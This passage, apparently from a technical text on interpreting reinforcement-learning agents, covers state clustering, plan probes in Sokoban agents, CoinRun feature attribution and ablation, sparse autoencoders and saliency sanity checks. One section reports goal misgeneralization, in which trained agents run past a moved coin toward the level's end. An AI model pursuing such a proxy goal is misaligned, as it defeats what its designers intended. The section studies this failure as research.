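Interpreting clusters by hand takes time and invites stories, so Zahavy and colleagues also built a model of the agent's movements automatically. They gave each state three coordinates, its two positions on the map and its value, and grouped the states with a version of k-means, a standard clustering method. The ordinary version assigns a state to the nearest cluster centre. Theirs assigns it to the centre μᵢ that minimizes

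Σ ‖xₛ − μᵢ‖², for s from t − w to t + w

so the w states before and after it count as well, and one odd frame in a long run stays with its neighbours. Each observed passage from one cluster to another becomes a skill, with an average length and reward. If the agent leaves cluster A 100 times and goes to B on 90 of them, the model gives that transition a probability of 0.9.

The program tried 15 to 25 clusters and windows of different lengths. It chose the model that did best on four criteria, including how well the model reproduced the DQN's value estimates and how predictable its transitions were. None of 10,000 models built from random clusters scored better, but random clusters are a weak baseline because they scatter successive frames. Clusters of raw pixels would have been a stronger one. The researchers also dropped transitions with a probability below 0.1, which makes the diagram look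 more orderly than the play. *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) presents a similar model for two Atari games as work in progress and reports no results for its selection criteria.

### A common map for different agents

Maps like these cannot be compared directly between agents, even if the agents play identically. Suppose one network represents a nearby enemy with its first hidden unit and another with its second. The same screen might produce activations of (3, 0) in one and (0, 3) in the other. Later weights can compensate for the swap, so the Q-values are equal, but the two points would lie about 4.2 apart on a joint map. Drawing separate maps doesn't help, because t-SNE places and rotates each one arbitrarily.

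Such and colleagues avoided the problem by using the Atari console's 1,024-bit memory, which has the same meaning for every agent playing the same game. They recorded the memory during play, reduced it to 50 dimensions and ran t-SNE on all the agents' states together, with a perplexity of 30. On the map for Seaquest, an A2C agent and one trained by evolution visited similar regions, which corresponded to the same mediocre way of playing, while Ape-X, the DQN variant, visited a different region.

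A second analysis supports this result without using t-SNE. Such and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a single frame which method had produced the agent. In Seaquest, the classifier most often confused A2C with the two evolutionary methods, as one would expect if agents from all three methods reach the same kinds of states.

The shared map has its own distortions because every bit initially has equal weight. If a game stores a counter as an ordinary binary number, going from 127 to 128 changes eight bits, while going from 128 to 129 changes one. Losing a life might also change only one or two. More importantly, the map shows only where agents go and includes no data from their networks. To compare what the networks represent, an experimenter could show them the same screens and compare the distances between screens within each network. In the example above, a second screen might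 give (2, 0) in one network and (0, 2) in the other. The distance between the two screens is then 1 in both networks, regardless of which unit responds to the enemy.

### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

The DQN's last hidden layer summarizes the current stack of frames. A recurrent agent's hidden activations may also contain unfinished computation, such as a plan it started several moves ago. Researchers have studied this most closely in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

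An agent such as MuZero has an explicit model of its environment and uses a search program to try out moves in it, so researchers can list the moves it considered. The deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent convolutional network that learns from reward alone, has neither an explicit model nor a search program. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DRC's solve rate rises by 4.7% if it receives the first screen ten times before it has to move. Planning could explain this improvement, but so could some other computation that benefits from repetition.

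Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plan. Their DRC has three layers, and each layer's memory is an 8×8 grid with 32 numbers per square. The network runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move. The researchers recorded the memory during 3,000 games. They then used what happened later in each game to label every square at every step with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it (up, down, left, right or never). A second set of labels gave the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

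They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these labels. For each class k, a probe computes a score

lₖ = wₖ · g(x, y)

where g(x, y) is the list of 32 numbers for a square and wₖ a list of 32 weights. The highest score wins. With five classes, that makes only 160 weights, too few for the probe to solve the puzzle by itself. Probes that received the board instead of the agent's memory did far worse, and giving a probe the memory of the eight surrounding squares as well hardly helped.

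Since no box ever leaves most squares, the researchers measured success with the macro F1 score, which weights every class equally. If 90% of the squares were labelled "never", a probe that always predicted "never" would be 90% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.19.

To display the plan, the program draws an arrow on each square for which the probe predicts a direction. The arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, although an arrow is sometimes missing. The paths change as the network computes. In some levels they grew forward from a box, in others backward from a target, and often several grew at once. Bush and colleagues describe this as a search from both ends. In one level, the arrows first followed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one.

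When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a game, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the macro F1 rose with the number of ticks. They interpret this as the plan getting better, but the score measures agreement with what the agent later did, so it would also rise if the agent were settling on a bad plan. Versions of the agent saved during training that had a higher F1 also solved more additional levels when given extra ticks, which suggests that F1 is related to plan quality. But both quantities tend to grow during training, which by itself would produce a correlation.

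### Altering the plan

A probe can find information that has no influence on the agent's moves, so Bush and colleagues also changed the memory. To mark a square with class k, they added the probe's weights for that class to the activations there:

g(x, y) ← g(x, y) + wₖ

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers marked squares on the short route "never" and marked the first square of the long route with the direction that led along it. They reapplied the "never" marks at every step, but stopped applying the direction once the agent had made that move. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random weights of about the same size.

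| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes were surprisingly effective in some runs, with a standard deviation of up to 38 points for the agent's route. The probe's weights still did much better on average, except perhaps for box routes in the first layer. This is good evidence that the agent uses this information, because the researchers supplied a direction for only one square of the long route and the network had to compute the rest. In the examples they show, the arrows also changed to follow the new route. But the researchers made the 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, and they suppressed the short route at every step, which left the agent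 few alternatives.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed another DRC of the same size, trained for two billion steps, and found that they could read its plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of its hidden state, 32 in each layer, and labelled most of them by hand. Twenty channels were active on squares from which a box would later move in a particular direction, ten did the same for the agent, and 29 combined several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel stores the second push until the first is done.

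To test the labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current screen. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Since the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The agent therefore depends on the plan it carries forward and doesn't simply plan again from each screen.

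They then edited activations in 10,000 recorded steps to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next action to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
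| Direction found by a probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Direction found by a probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The highest scores are the least informative about planning, because changing the last channels before the output changes the action in almost any network, whether or not the action was planned. The path channels are more informative. For boxes they did only slightly better than the probe, with overlapping margins of error, but for the agent's own movement the difference was large. The 53.2% for the agent channels probably understates their role, because it includes steps where the agent is pushing a box, when these channels have little effect.

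Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to the fact that probes find whatever predicts the plan, including channels that merely correlate with it. In an invented example, channel u is 1 when a box will go right and 0 otherwise, and channel c always contains a copy of u that no later layer uses. A probe that uses only c predicts the direction perfectly. Adding the probe's weights to the activations changes c, so the display shows a new plan, but the agent's behavior stays the same. A probe that divides its weight equally between u and c also predicts perfectly, but only half of the change it makes goes to u, the channel that affects the agent's behavior.

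The 20.7% doesn't contradict Bush and colleagues' 98.8%. They changed many squares over a whole game in levels with two clear routes, whereas the lower figure comes from single steps in ordinary levels, where the box plan often determines where the agent goes.

### How the network builds a path

Because each path channel has a fixed meaning, Taufeeque and colleagues could also interpret the weights between them. Some filters copy activity one square further along a channel's direction, which extends a path forward from a box. Others extend it backward from a target. Weaker filters make the path turn. Walls produce negative activations, which travel back along the path and erase it, so another route can replace it. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until one remains.

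The researchers tested several of these steps by interfering with them. In one level, the search hit a wall and backed up. When the researchers made the negative activations at the wall positive, the plan went straight through it. Over transitions from 512 levels, the same change stopped the plan from being erased in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels, where negative activations also have other uses.

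The researchers also used their knowledge of how paths grow to fix a failure. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on larger ones its paths faded before reaching the target. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 raised the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. With larger factors, the plan could get stuck in a loop.

Another experiment showed that the agent doesn't compare path lengths. It loses 0.1 points per step, so it should take the shorter of two routes, and normally it does. The researchers placed two unfinished paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to the target. The agent chose the longer path. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The agent favours short routes because they usually connect first, which a display of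 the finished plan would not have revealed.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained network that searches for ways to achieve a goal, and say it settles whether such agents exist. Whether they are right depends largely on how one defines the term. They describe the activations in the path channels as similar to Q-values, but these activations include no discount or cost per step, and the competition between directions has built-in biases.

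The same kinds of channels and filters appeared in four more DRCs trained from different random starts, so the mechanism isn't an accident of one training run. It is less certain whether other designs develop it, because a DRC's memory has the same layout as the board and its filters move information one square at a time, which suits a method that draws paths on a grid. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different convolutional design. Even in the network researchers understand best, 21 channels have no label, and nobody has explained how it decides when to leave one box and work on another.

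## A full worked case: the CoinRun agent

In a 2020 study, researchers used several visualization methods on the same agent, which few others have done. The agent played the platform game CoinRun. The researchers tried to generate inputs, collected dataset examples, divided the agent's predictions among its hidden activations, used the result to explain particular mistakes, and edited the weights to check their explanations.

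The agent is an actor-critic network trained with PPO, not a DQN. One of its outputs estimates the value of the state (the critic), and the others give the policy (the actor). Most of the steps also work on a DQN, with changes set out below.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so the supply is practically unlimited. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, so the value output estimates the probability that the agent will get the coin, reduced a little for each step remaining. With the study's discount factor of 0.999, a coin that the agent is sure to get in 100 steps has a value of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about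 90% of the bonus.

### Taking time out of the problem

The researchers made three choices so they didn't have to visualize several frames at once. The agent has no memory, it receives a single 64 × 64 pixel colour frame, and the game draws the player's velocity in the top left corner of that frame. One small square is black when the player moves left at full speed and white when it moves right at full speed. A second square does the same for vertical movement. The squares don't show how enemies are moving, but enemies leave white trails.

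They also designed the network to be easy to study. They reduced the original design's 12 convolutional layers to 5, which seemed to make the most difference because it concentrated object detection in the third layer. They also removed the connections that let information skip layers and chose pooling that passes the gradient back more evenly. After about two billion training steps, the agent failed only one level in 200. The same procedure will probably give less tidy results on an ordinary agent.

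For a DQN, the steps change as follows:

| Step | CoinRun agent | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an output to explain | the value V | the highest Q-value for expected reward, or the gap between two Q-values for the choice of action |
| Show dataset examples | patches of one frame | the same patch from all four frames |
| Divide the output among hidden activations | integrated gradients of V | integrated gradients of the chosen Q-value or gap |
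| Group the channels | matrix factorization | unchanged |
| Find wrong predictions | advantage estimates | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |
| Test a feature | remove it from the next layer's weights | unchanged |

A DQN chooses its actions by comparing the same Q-values that predict reward, whereas the CoinRun agent's critic helps to train the actor but plays no part in choosing actions after training. A map of V therefore explains what the agent predicts, and explaining its actions requires a separate map of the policy outputs.

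### Clouds of colour, then real patches

The researchers first tried activation maximization. It produced pictures comparable to those from an image classifier for the first layer, but featureless clouds of colour for every later layer. Direct synthesis had failed similarly on Atari agents.

The researchers tried many remedies, but none noticeably improved the pictures. They used larger and smaller jitter, different objectives, and combinations of channels in place of single channels. They penalized strong activations in the first layer, because the clouds tended toward pure black, white, red and other extreme colours, but this only shrank the extreme region. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated figures, and on frames with added noise.

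Their explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual ability. A few pixels in a certain arrangement are enough to recognize a buzzsaw among the handful of things that appear in the game. Such a detector works on real frames but behaves unpredictably on other images, which make up most of what activation maximization searches.

Dataset examples worked much better. The researchers sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's play, far apart in time so that they would differ. They grouped the third layer's channels into 16 directions and displayed the patches that activated each direction most. They could then label most of the directions by hand, with labels such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle", "left end of platform" and "short left-facing wall".

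Some labels were less clean, such as "velocity info or left edge of screen". In CoinRun the player is always in the centre of the frame and the velocity is always shown in the corner, so a channel can respond to two unrelated things in two places. For each position on the screen, the researchers found the frame that activated the direction most strongly there, then arranged the resulting patches in the shape of the screen. For the coin direction, the display was mostly blank on the left, where coins never appear, except for white squares in the top left corner. These squares signal that the player is running right at full speed, so the direction responds to that signal as well as to coins. An ordinary set of top patches could easily have missed the second response.

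Selecting the strongest examples can also mislead. All the top patches for the direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contain buzzsaws, but during play the direction often responds to platforms without buzzsaws.

### Dividing the value among hidden activations

Dataset examples show what a direction responds to, but not whether the response affects the agent's output. Saliency maps usually estimate this effect for individual pixels. The researchers instead estimated it for activations in the third layer, where the network had already detected objects.

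Let A(x) be the activations of that layer for frame x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). One could multiply each activation by the gradient of F at A(x). But that gradient describes only a small change from the present activations, and it may be close to zero for a feature that is so strong that a little more of it makes no difference. The method of integrated gradients instead starts with all the activations at zero, raises them together to their actual strength, and averages the gradient along the way:

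attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F( αA(x) ) dα

The symbol ⊙ means that each activation is multiplied by its own average gradient, so the result has one number for every channel at every position.

These numbers add up to something definite. Write a for A(x) and aᵢ for a single activation. By the chain rule, the rate at which F(αa) changes as α grows is the sum of each aᵢ times its gradient, so

Σᵢ aᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ (αa) dα = ∫₀¹ (d/dα) F(αa) dα = F(a) − F(0) = V(x) − F(0)

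Here is an invented example with two activations, one for a coin and one for a buzzsaw:

F(coin, buzzsaw) = 0.5 + 0.4 × min(coin, 1) − 0.1 × buzzsaw

If the coin activation is 2 and the buzzsaw activation is 1, the value is 0.8. The coin's gradient is zero here because its activation is above 1, so the coin's attribution under the simpler method is also zero. Along the path from zero, the gradient is 0.4 for the first half and zero for the second, an average of 0.2. The coin's attribution is therefore 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the buzzsaw's is −0.1. They add up to 0.3, which is the final value of 0.8 minus the value of 0.5 at the start of the path.

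The program averages the gradient at ten points, so the sum is approximate. The sum also covers only the difference from F(0), the value the network computes when all the layer's activations are zero. In the CoinRun agent, F(0) was of the same order as the average value, so the attributions show roughly what makes a frame better or worse than usual. The researchers call positive attribution "good news" and negative attribution "bad news".

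For a DQN, F can be the difference Q(left) − Q(right). Gradients and integrals are linear, so the attributions for this difference equal those for Q(left) minus those for Q(right).

### From 32 channels to a few objects

The third layer has 32 channels, too many to show in different colours on one frame. The researchers reduced them with non-negative matrix factorization. They put the attributions from a few thousand frames into a matrix M, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel, and approximated it as

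M ≈ WH, with no negative numbers in W or H

Each row of H is a group of channels with fixed weights, and W records how strongly each group appears at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers first split every row of attributions into its positive and negative parts. A row of (0.03, −0.02) becomes (0.03, 0) and (0, 0.02), and both go into the matrix.

They had used the same factorization on plain activations to find the 16 directions above. When they wanted only a few groups, factorizing the attributions found more important ones, because a channel that responds strongly to something irrelevant gets little attribution. With four groups, they found buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the player or an enemy moving right. Each group consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the factorization mostly selected the channels that mattered. The network already had a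 separate channel for each main object.

The finished display plays a recorded game with the attributions drawn over it, using one colour per object, and shows the value and the chosen action alongside. The researchers had to blur the colours slightly because attribution was concentrated in very few places. In one frame, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the total.

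Some of the attribution signs don't make sense. In the same frame, a buzzsaw had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right beside it. The researchers suspect this happens because some objects always appear together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% there, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with the same predictions.

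### Explaining particular mistakes

The researchers used the display to go through some of the agent's rare failures step by step. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the player was in the air. The agent steered right, and when the buzzsaw reappeared, it was too late to avoid it. In another, the platform the player was about to land on moved below the edge of the screen, and the agent didn't steer far enough to reach it. An agent with memory could have handled both cases, so leaving out memory, which made the network easy to visualize, also caused some of the failures. Bad luck often contributed, because the agent draws its actions at random from the policy's probabilities.

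In a third failure, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump. The same button makes the player step down from a box, and there was an enemy below.

To find errors in the predictions, the researchers didn't watch whole games. They computed an advantage estimate for every step, which adds up the surprises that follow it:

Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ δₜ₊ₖ, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

They set λ to 0.95, so surprises further in the future count for less. An unusually high or low total means that something unexpected happened or the estimate was wrong.

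This search found two frames in which the network detected something that wasn't there. In one, the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall, and the predicted success rose from 95% to 98% for one step. In the other, the buzzsaw feature responded to the player, who was grey-blue and crouched against a mottled background, and the prediction fell from 94% to 85%. Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

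These explanations are more specific than the interpretations of saliency maps that Atrey and colleagues criticized, because they identify the feature, the object and the effect on the prediction. They are also easy to test. Painting over the yellow-brown shape should return the prediction to 95%, and moving the same shape away from the wall would show whether the wall contributed. However, the researchers chose which failures to present, so we can't tell how often the display makes the cause of a failure clear.

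### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

The researchers' main check was to remove a feature and see whether the right ability disappeared. If v is the direction for buzzsaws, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

deletes the part of any activation vector that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. With three channels and v = (0, 1, 0), it turns (2, 5, 1) into (2, 0, 1). The researchers multiplied the weights of the next layer by P, so that everything after the third layer works as if the feature were never active. Since each direction was almost a single channel, this is nearly the same as setting that channel's outgoing weights to zero.

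They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what the player had hit:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

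Removing the buzzsaw feature multiplied buzzsaw deaths by 34 and left deaths from other causes about the same. Removing the enemy feature had no effect on buzzsaw deaths, so damage to just any channel doesn't explain the increase. Deaths from right-moving enemies also rose in the third row, possibly because enemies can turn around.

The last row shows how much of the ability was left. Total blindness raises the failure rate by 31.83 points (32.20 − 0.37), and the edit raised it by 12.39 points, about 39% as much. The agent must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the display did not show. Repeating the edit on further directions raised this to around 50%, and beyond that the agent's other abilities began to get worse.

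The edit therefore confirms the label, but it doesn't show that the interpretation is complete. The researchers also found the feature by its effect on the value estimate but measured the edit by its effect on behaviour, so the edit tests something slightly different from what the display shows. Editing the feature could still change behaviour because the actor and the critic share the third layer.

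### The diversity hypothesis

All of these features came from one layer. The first layers seemed to contain memorized combinations of colours, and the later ones mixed objects in ways the researchers couldn't interpret. The researchers noticed that CoinRun's level generator also works with objects. It places walls, buzzsaws and enemies differently each time, but uses the same few images for them, and the rules of the game never change.

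They concluded that this might be more than a coincidence, and proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that people can usually make sense of a network's features at a given level, such as that of objects, if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. They argue for the "only if" because a network trained on data with little variety can memorize, so it doesn't need to develop a general detector that a person would recognize. They are less sure of the "if", since a feature must also be useful for the task.

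To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on different numbers of levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers then rated eight features of every agent without being told the number of levels. They judged whether a feature kept to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table gives averages over the two agents, and for the ratings also the lowest and highest of the four scores:

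| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so even the agents trained on few levels had learned them. The value estimate of an agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly through each level, as if the agent had memorized how many steps were left. Its features picked out irrelevant background objects.

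The trend is large, but the ratings are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers admit that the smooth value curves could have revealed which agents were trained on few levels. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which biases the results toward a clear trend. They call the results illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

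Interpretability also doesn't seem to simply follow generalization. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the share of unseen levels completed rose by 11 points, while the ratings didn't improve. The experiment with random figures and noise counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, because adding variety to the pictures didn't improve activation maximization. The researchers suggest that variety may matter only if the task requires the agent to deal with it.

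A DQN usually trains on one Atari game with no random levels, so the hypothesis predicts few readable features. The Atari Model Zoo is a partial counterexample, since some of its Seaquest units clearly responded to the submarine. But the submarine can be almost anywhere on the screen, so the game does vary in the way that matters for that feature.

### Later evidence on diversity

Nobody seems to have repeated the rating experiment on another game. The closest later studies test parts of the argument on other kinds of network.

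*Facts in Stats* (2025) supports the claim that diverse training data lead to general features. The experimenters trained language models on text with low or high diversity, then retrained only the last layer. A model from low-diversity training barely improved, even when the new data were diverse, so the problem was in its features. A model from high-diversity training performed perfectly even when its last layer was retrained on low-diversity data, but its features got worse when the whole model continued training on such data. The study measured how well the models generalized and did not test whether people could interpret the features.

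*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether a network has a single correct interpretation. The researchers trained networks on 100 data distributions, from unbalanced (0.8 bits of entropy) to balanced (2.0 bits), and counted the circuits, or parts of the network, that could each account for its behaviour. Networks trained on more balanced data had fewer competing circuits (p = 0.001) and fewer interpretations in total (p = 0.018). This fits the hypothesis, because a feature is hard to interpret if many accounts of it work equally well. But each circuit had more interpretations when the data were balanced, and there was no significant effect when the researchers started from algorithms instead of circuits. The fitted line also predicts about −96 circuits at 2.0 bits, and a negative count is impossible, so the line is more reliable for the direction of the trend than for its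 size.

A large experiment with human observers examined scale rather than diversity, and found that neither larger models nor larger datasets made individual units in image classifiers easier to interpret.

Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, is one of the few who have visualized a DQN on CoinRun. He trained five agents on ten levels for a million steps each and made Grad-CAM and relevance maps. The DQN's maps stayed diffuse and often highlighted the wrong places, while those of an agent with an added reward for curiosity came to highlight platform edges and things to collect. This is weak evidence about DQNs in general, because this one hardly learned to play. Pandev also used only ten levels, and the earlier study's features were mostly unreadable even at 100. He takes blurry reconstructions as a further sign that the DQN had a poor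 representation, but he trained the network that produced them on the frames each agent had collected, without using the agent's activations.

### Sparse autoencoders in place of factorization

Since 2025, researchers looking for features in agents have tended to use sparse autoencoders where the CoinRun study used matrix factorization. Factorization can find at most as many useful groups as the layer has channels, while a sparse autoencoder can have many more features than the layer has neurons.

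DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a DQN trained for a simple task. Some of the autoencoder's features were interpretable, which suggests that this step carries over to Q-values. Many others were dead, meaning they never became active. Autoencoders trained on the most effective DQNs had a consistent number of dead features, and DuPlessie suggests that the number of live features may reflect how many the task needs.

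*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) reports that the number of live units in agents, classifiers and other networks depends on an offset in a layer's inputs. A higher offset left fewer units alive at the end of training, so two networks can have different numbers of dead units even if they learned equally well. The main experiments used small networks and three Atari games.

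*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a requirement similar to factorizing attributions instead of activations. The agent plays a game in which it chooses shapes and buckets according to a rule. The autoencoder has to reconstruct the agent's activations from a sparse code, and a second output has to predict the agent's action scores from the same code. This favours features that matter for the action. The researchers also replaced the kind of subjective rating used for CoinRun with a count. For a feature j and a concept c, such as "the agent picks this shape", they compute

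precision = P( c is true | feature j is active )

If a feature is active in 50 decisions and the agent picks a circle in 45 of them, the feature's precision for circles is 0.9. Anyone can repeat this count, but it covers only concepts that somebody thought to list.

Researchers now study failures in robots too. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looks for features associated with success or failure in a robot policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It trains an autoencoder with 2,048 features on 500 attempts, keeping the 64 strongest features at each step. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) has a similar aim. Comparing many attempts avoids relying on hand-picked failures. But a feature that is active before a failure may be a symptom of it, such as a detector for a cup that is already tipping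 over. Deleting the feature from the weights and counting failures by cause, as in CoinRun, would help tell symptoms from causes.

### Moving the coin

The most important follow-up tested what agents do when the coin is moved. In ordinary levels, the coin is always at the right end, beside a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent from the 2020 study did the same. In a replication with 100,000 training levels, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, though it may have hit many of the coins by accident on its way to the right.

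This is surprising because the earlier display showed coins as a positive sign. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value on 950 frames from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also applied the 2020 study's tools to levels where the coin had been moved. The coin generally got no positive attribution, and the features mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

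The last comparison has two weaknesses. The modified levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the velocity squares in the corner, so the frames were unfamiliar in more than one way. The team also recomputed the directions from the modified levels, so the original coin direction might still have had some attribution there without being among the strongest.

Even so, the result shows how a correct display can suggest a wrong conclusion. If a coin always appears beside the end wall, a detector for coins and a detector for coins beside walls have the same dataset examples. The shape that the agent mistook for a coin was also next to a wall. The 2020 researchers had warned that the network could divide credit between the coin and the wall in many ways without changing its predictions on ordinary levels. Moving the coin distinguishes between these possibilities, and in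 Langosco and colleagues' agents, the coin alone had almost no value.

They also found that the actor and the critic had learned different things. When they made the end wall permeable, the value was highest when the player stood just to the left of it. If the policy had followed the value, the player would have stayed there, but it went through the wall in all 114 cases. An accurate map of the critic's value can therefore be misleading about what the actor will do.

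Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to ignore it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The diversity hypothesis predicts that agents trained in these more varied ways also have cleaner coin features. Rating their features as was done for the agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels would test this directly.

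### A maze agent that tracks its cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies another of Langosco and colleagues' agents. This agent was trained to reach a piece of cheese in random mazes, and the cheese was always within a 5 × 5 region in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the square where the two routes part, predict its destination with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

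A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To test these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely action where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, though other things have some influence.

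The researchers then set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of the channels, to 5.5. The agent often walked to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this effect by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions that lead to a target square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this measure averaged 0.647 over all squares when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese to the square worked better, so the network has other ways of locating it. The CoinRun agent's remaining ability to dodge buzzsaws had suggested similar redundancy.

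This agent is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the diversity hypothesis, because the channels track the cheese all over the maze even though it appeared only in one corner during training. But the mazes were random and the cheese moved within its corner, which may have been enough variety for a general detector to form. The network also has 15 convolutional layers and the skip connections that the CoinRun researchers had removed, so readable channels don't depend on their simplified design.

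## Checking whether a visualization is right

Saliency maps and generated images can look convincing when they are wrong. The patterns in them may come from the input, the drawing method or a generator rather than from anything the network has learned. An experimenter can run the following checks, starting with the easiest, before accepting a picture as an explanation.

| Check | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
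|---|---|---|
| Replace the learned weights with random ones and redraw the picture | The picture owes little to training | Whether the picture is accurate |
| Compare a generated input with real clips or visited states | The unit responds to the generated input in a way unrelated to real inputs | Which part of the real inputs matters |
| Ask people to predict the unit's responses | The picture tells people no more than real examples do | Whether the unit affects the output |
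| Write down a prediction, then change the input or the weights | The proposed explanation is wrong about this change | Other explanations that predict the same result |
| Count actions and rewards over whole episodes | The effect is too small or brief to matter | Situations that the episodes didn't include |

### Replacing the learned weights

An edge detector marks abrupt changes in brightness. It contains no trained network, yet its output looks much like some saliency maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed a test of whether a map depends on what the network learned. They drew a map for a trained network, replaced the weights with random numbers, drew the map again for the same image and measured how similar the two maps were. A map that barely changes can't show what the network learned, because the randomized network has learned nothing.

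They randomized the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they started with the output layer and worked back one layer at a time until no learned weights remained. In the independent version, they randomized a single layer and left the others unchanged. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the training images right, which it could do only by memorizing them. They compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

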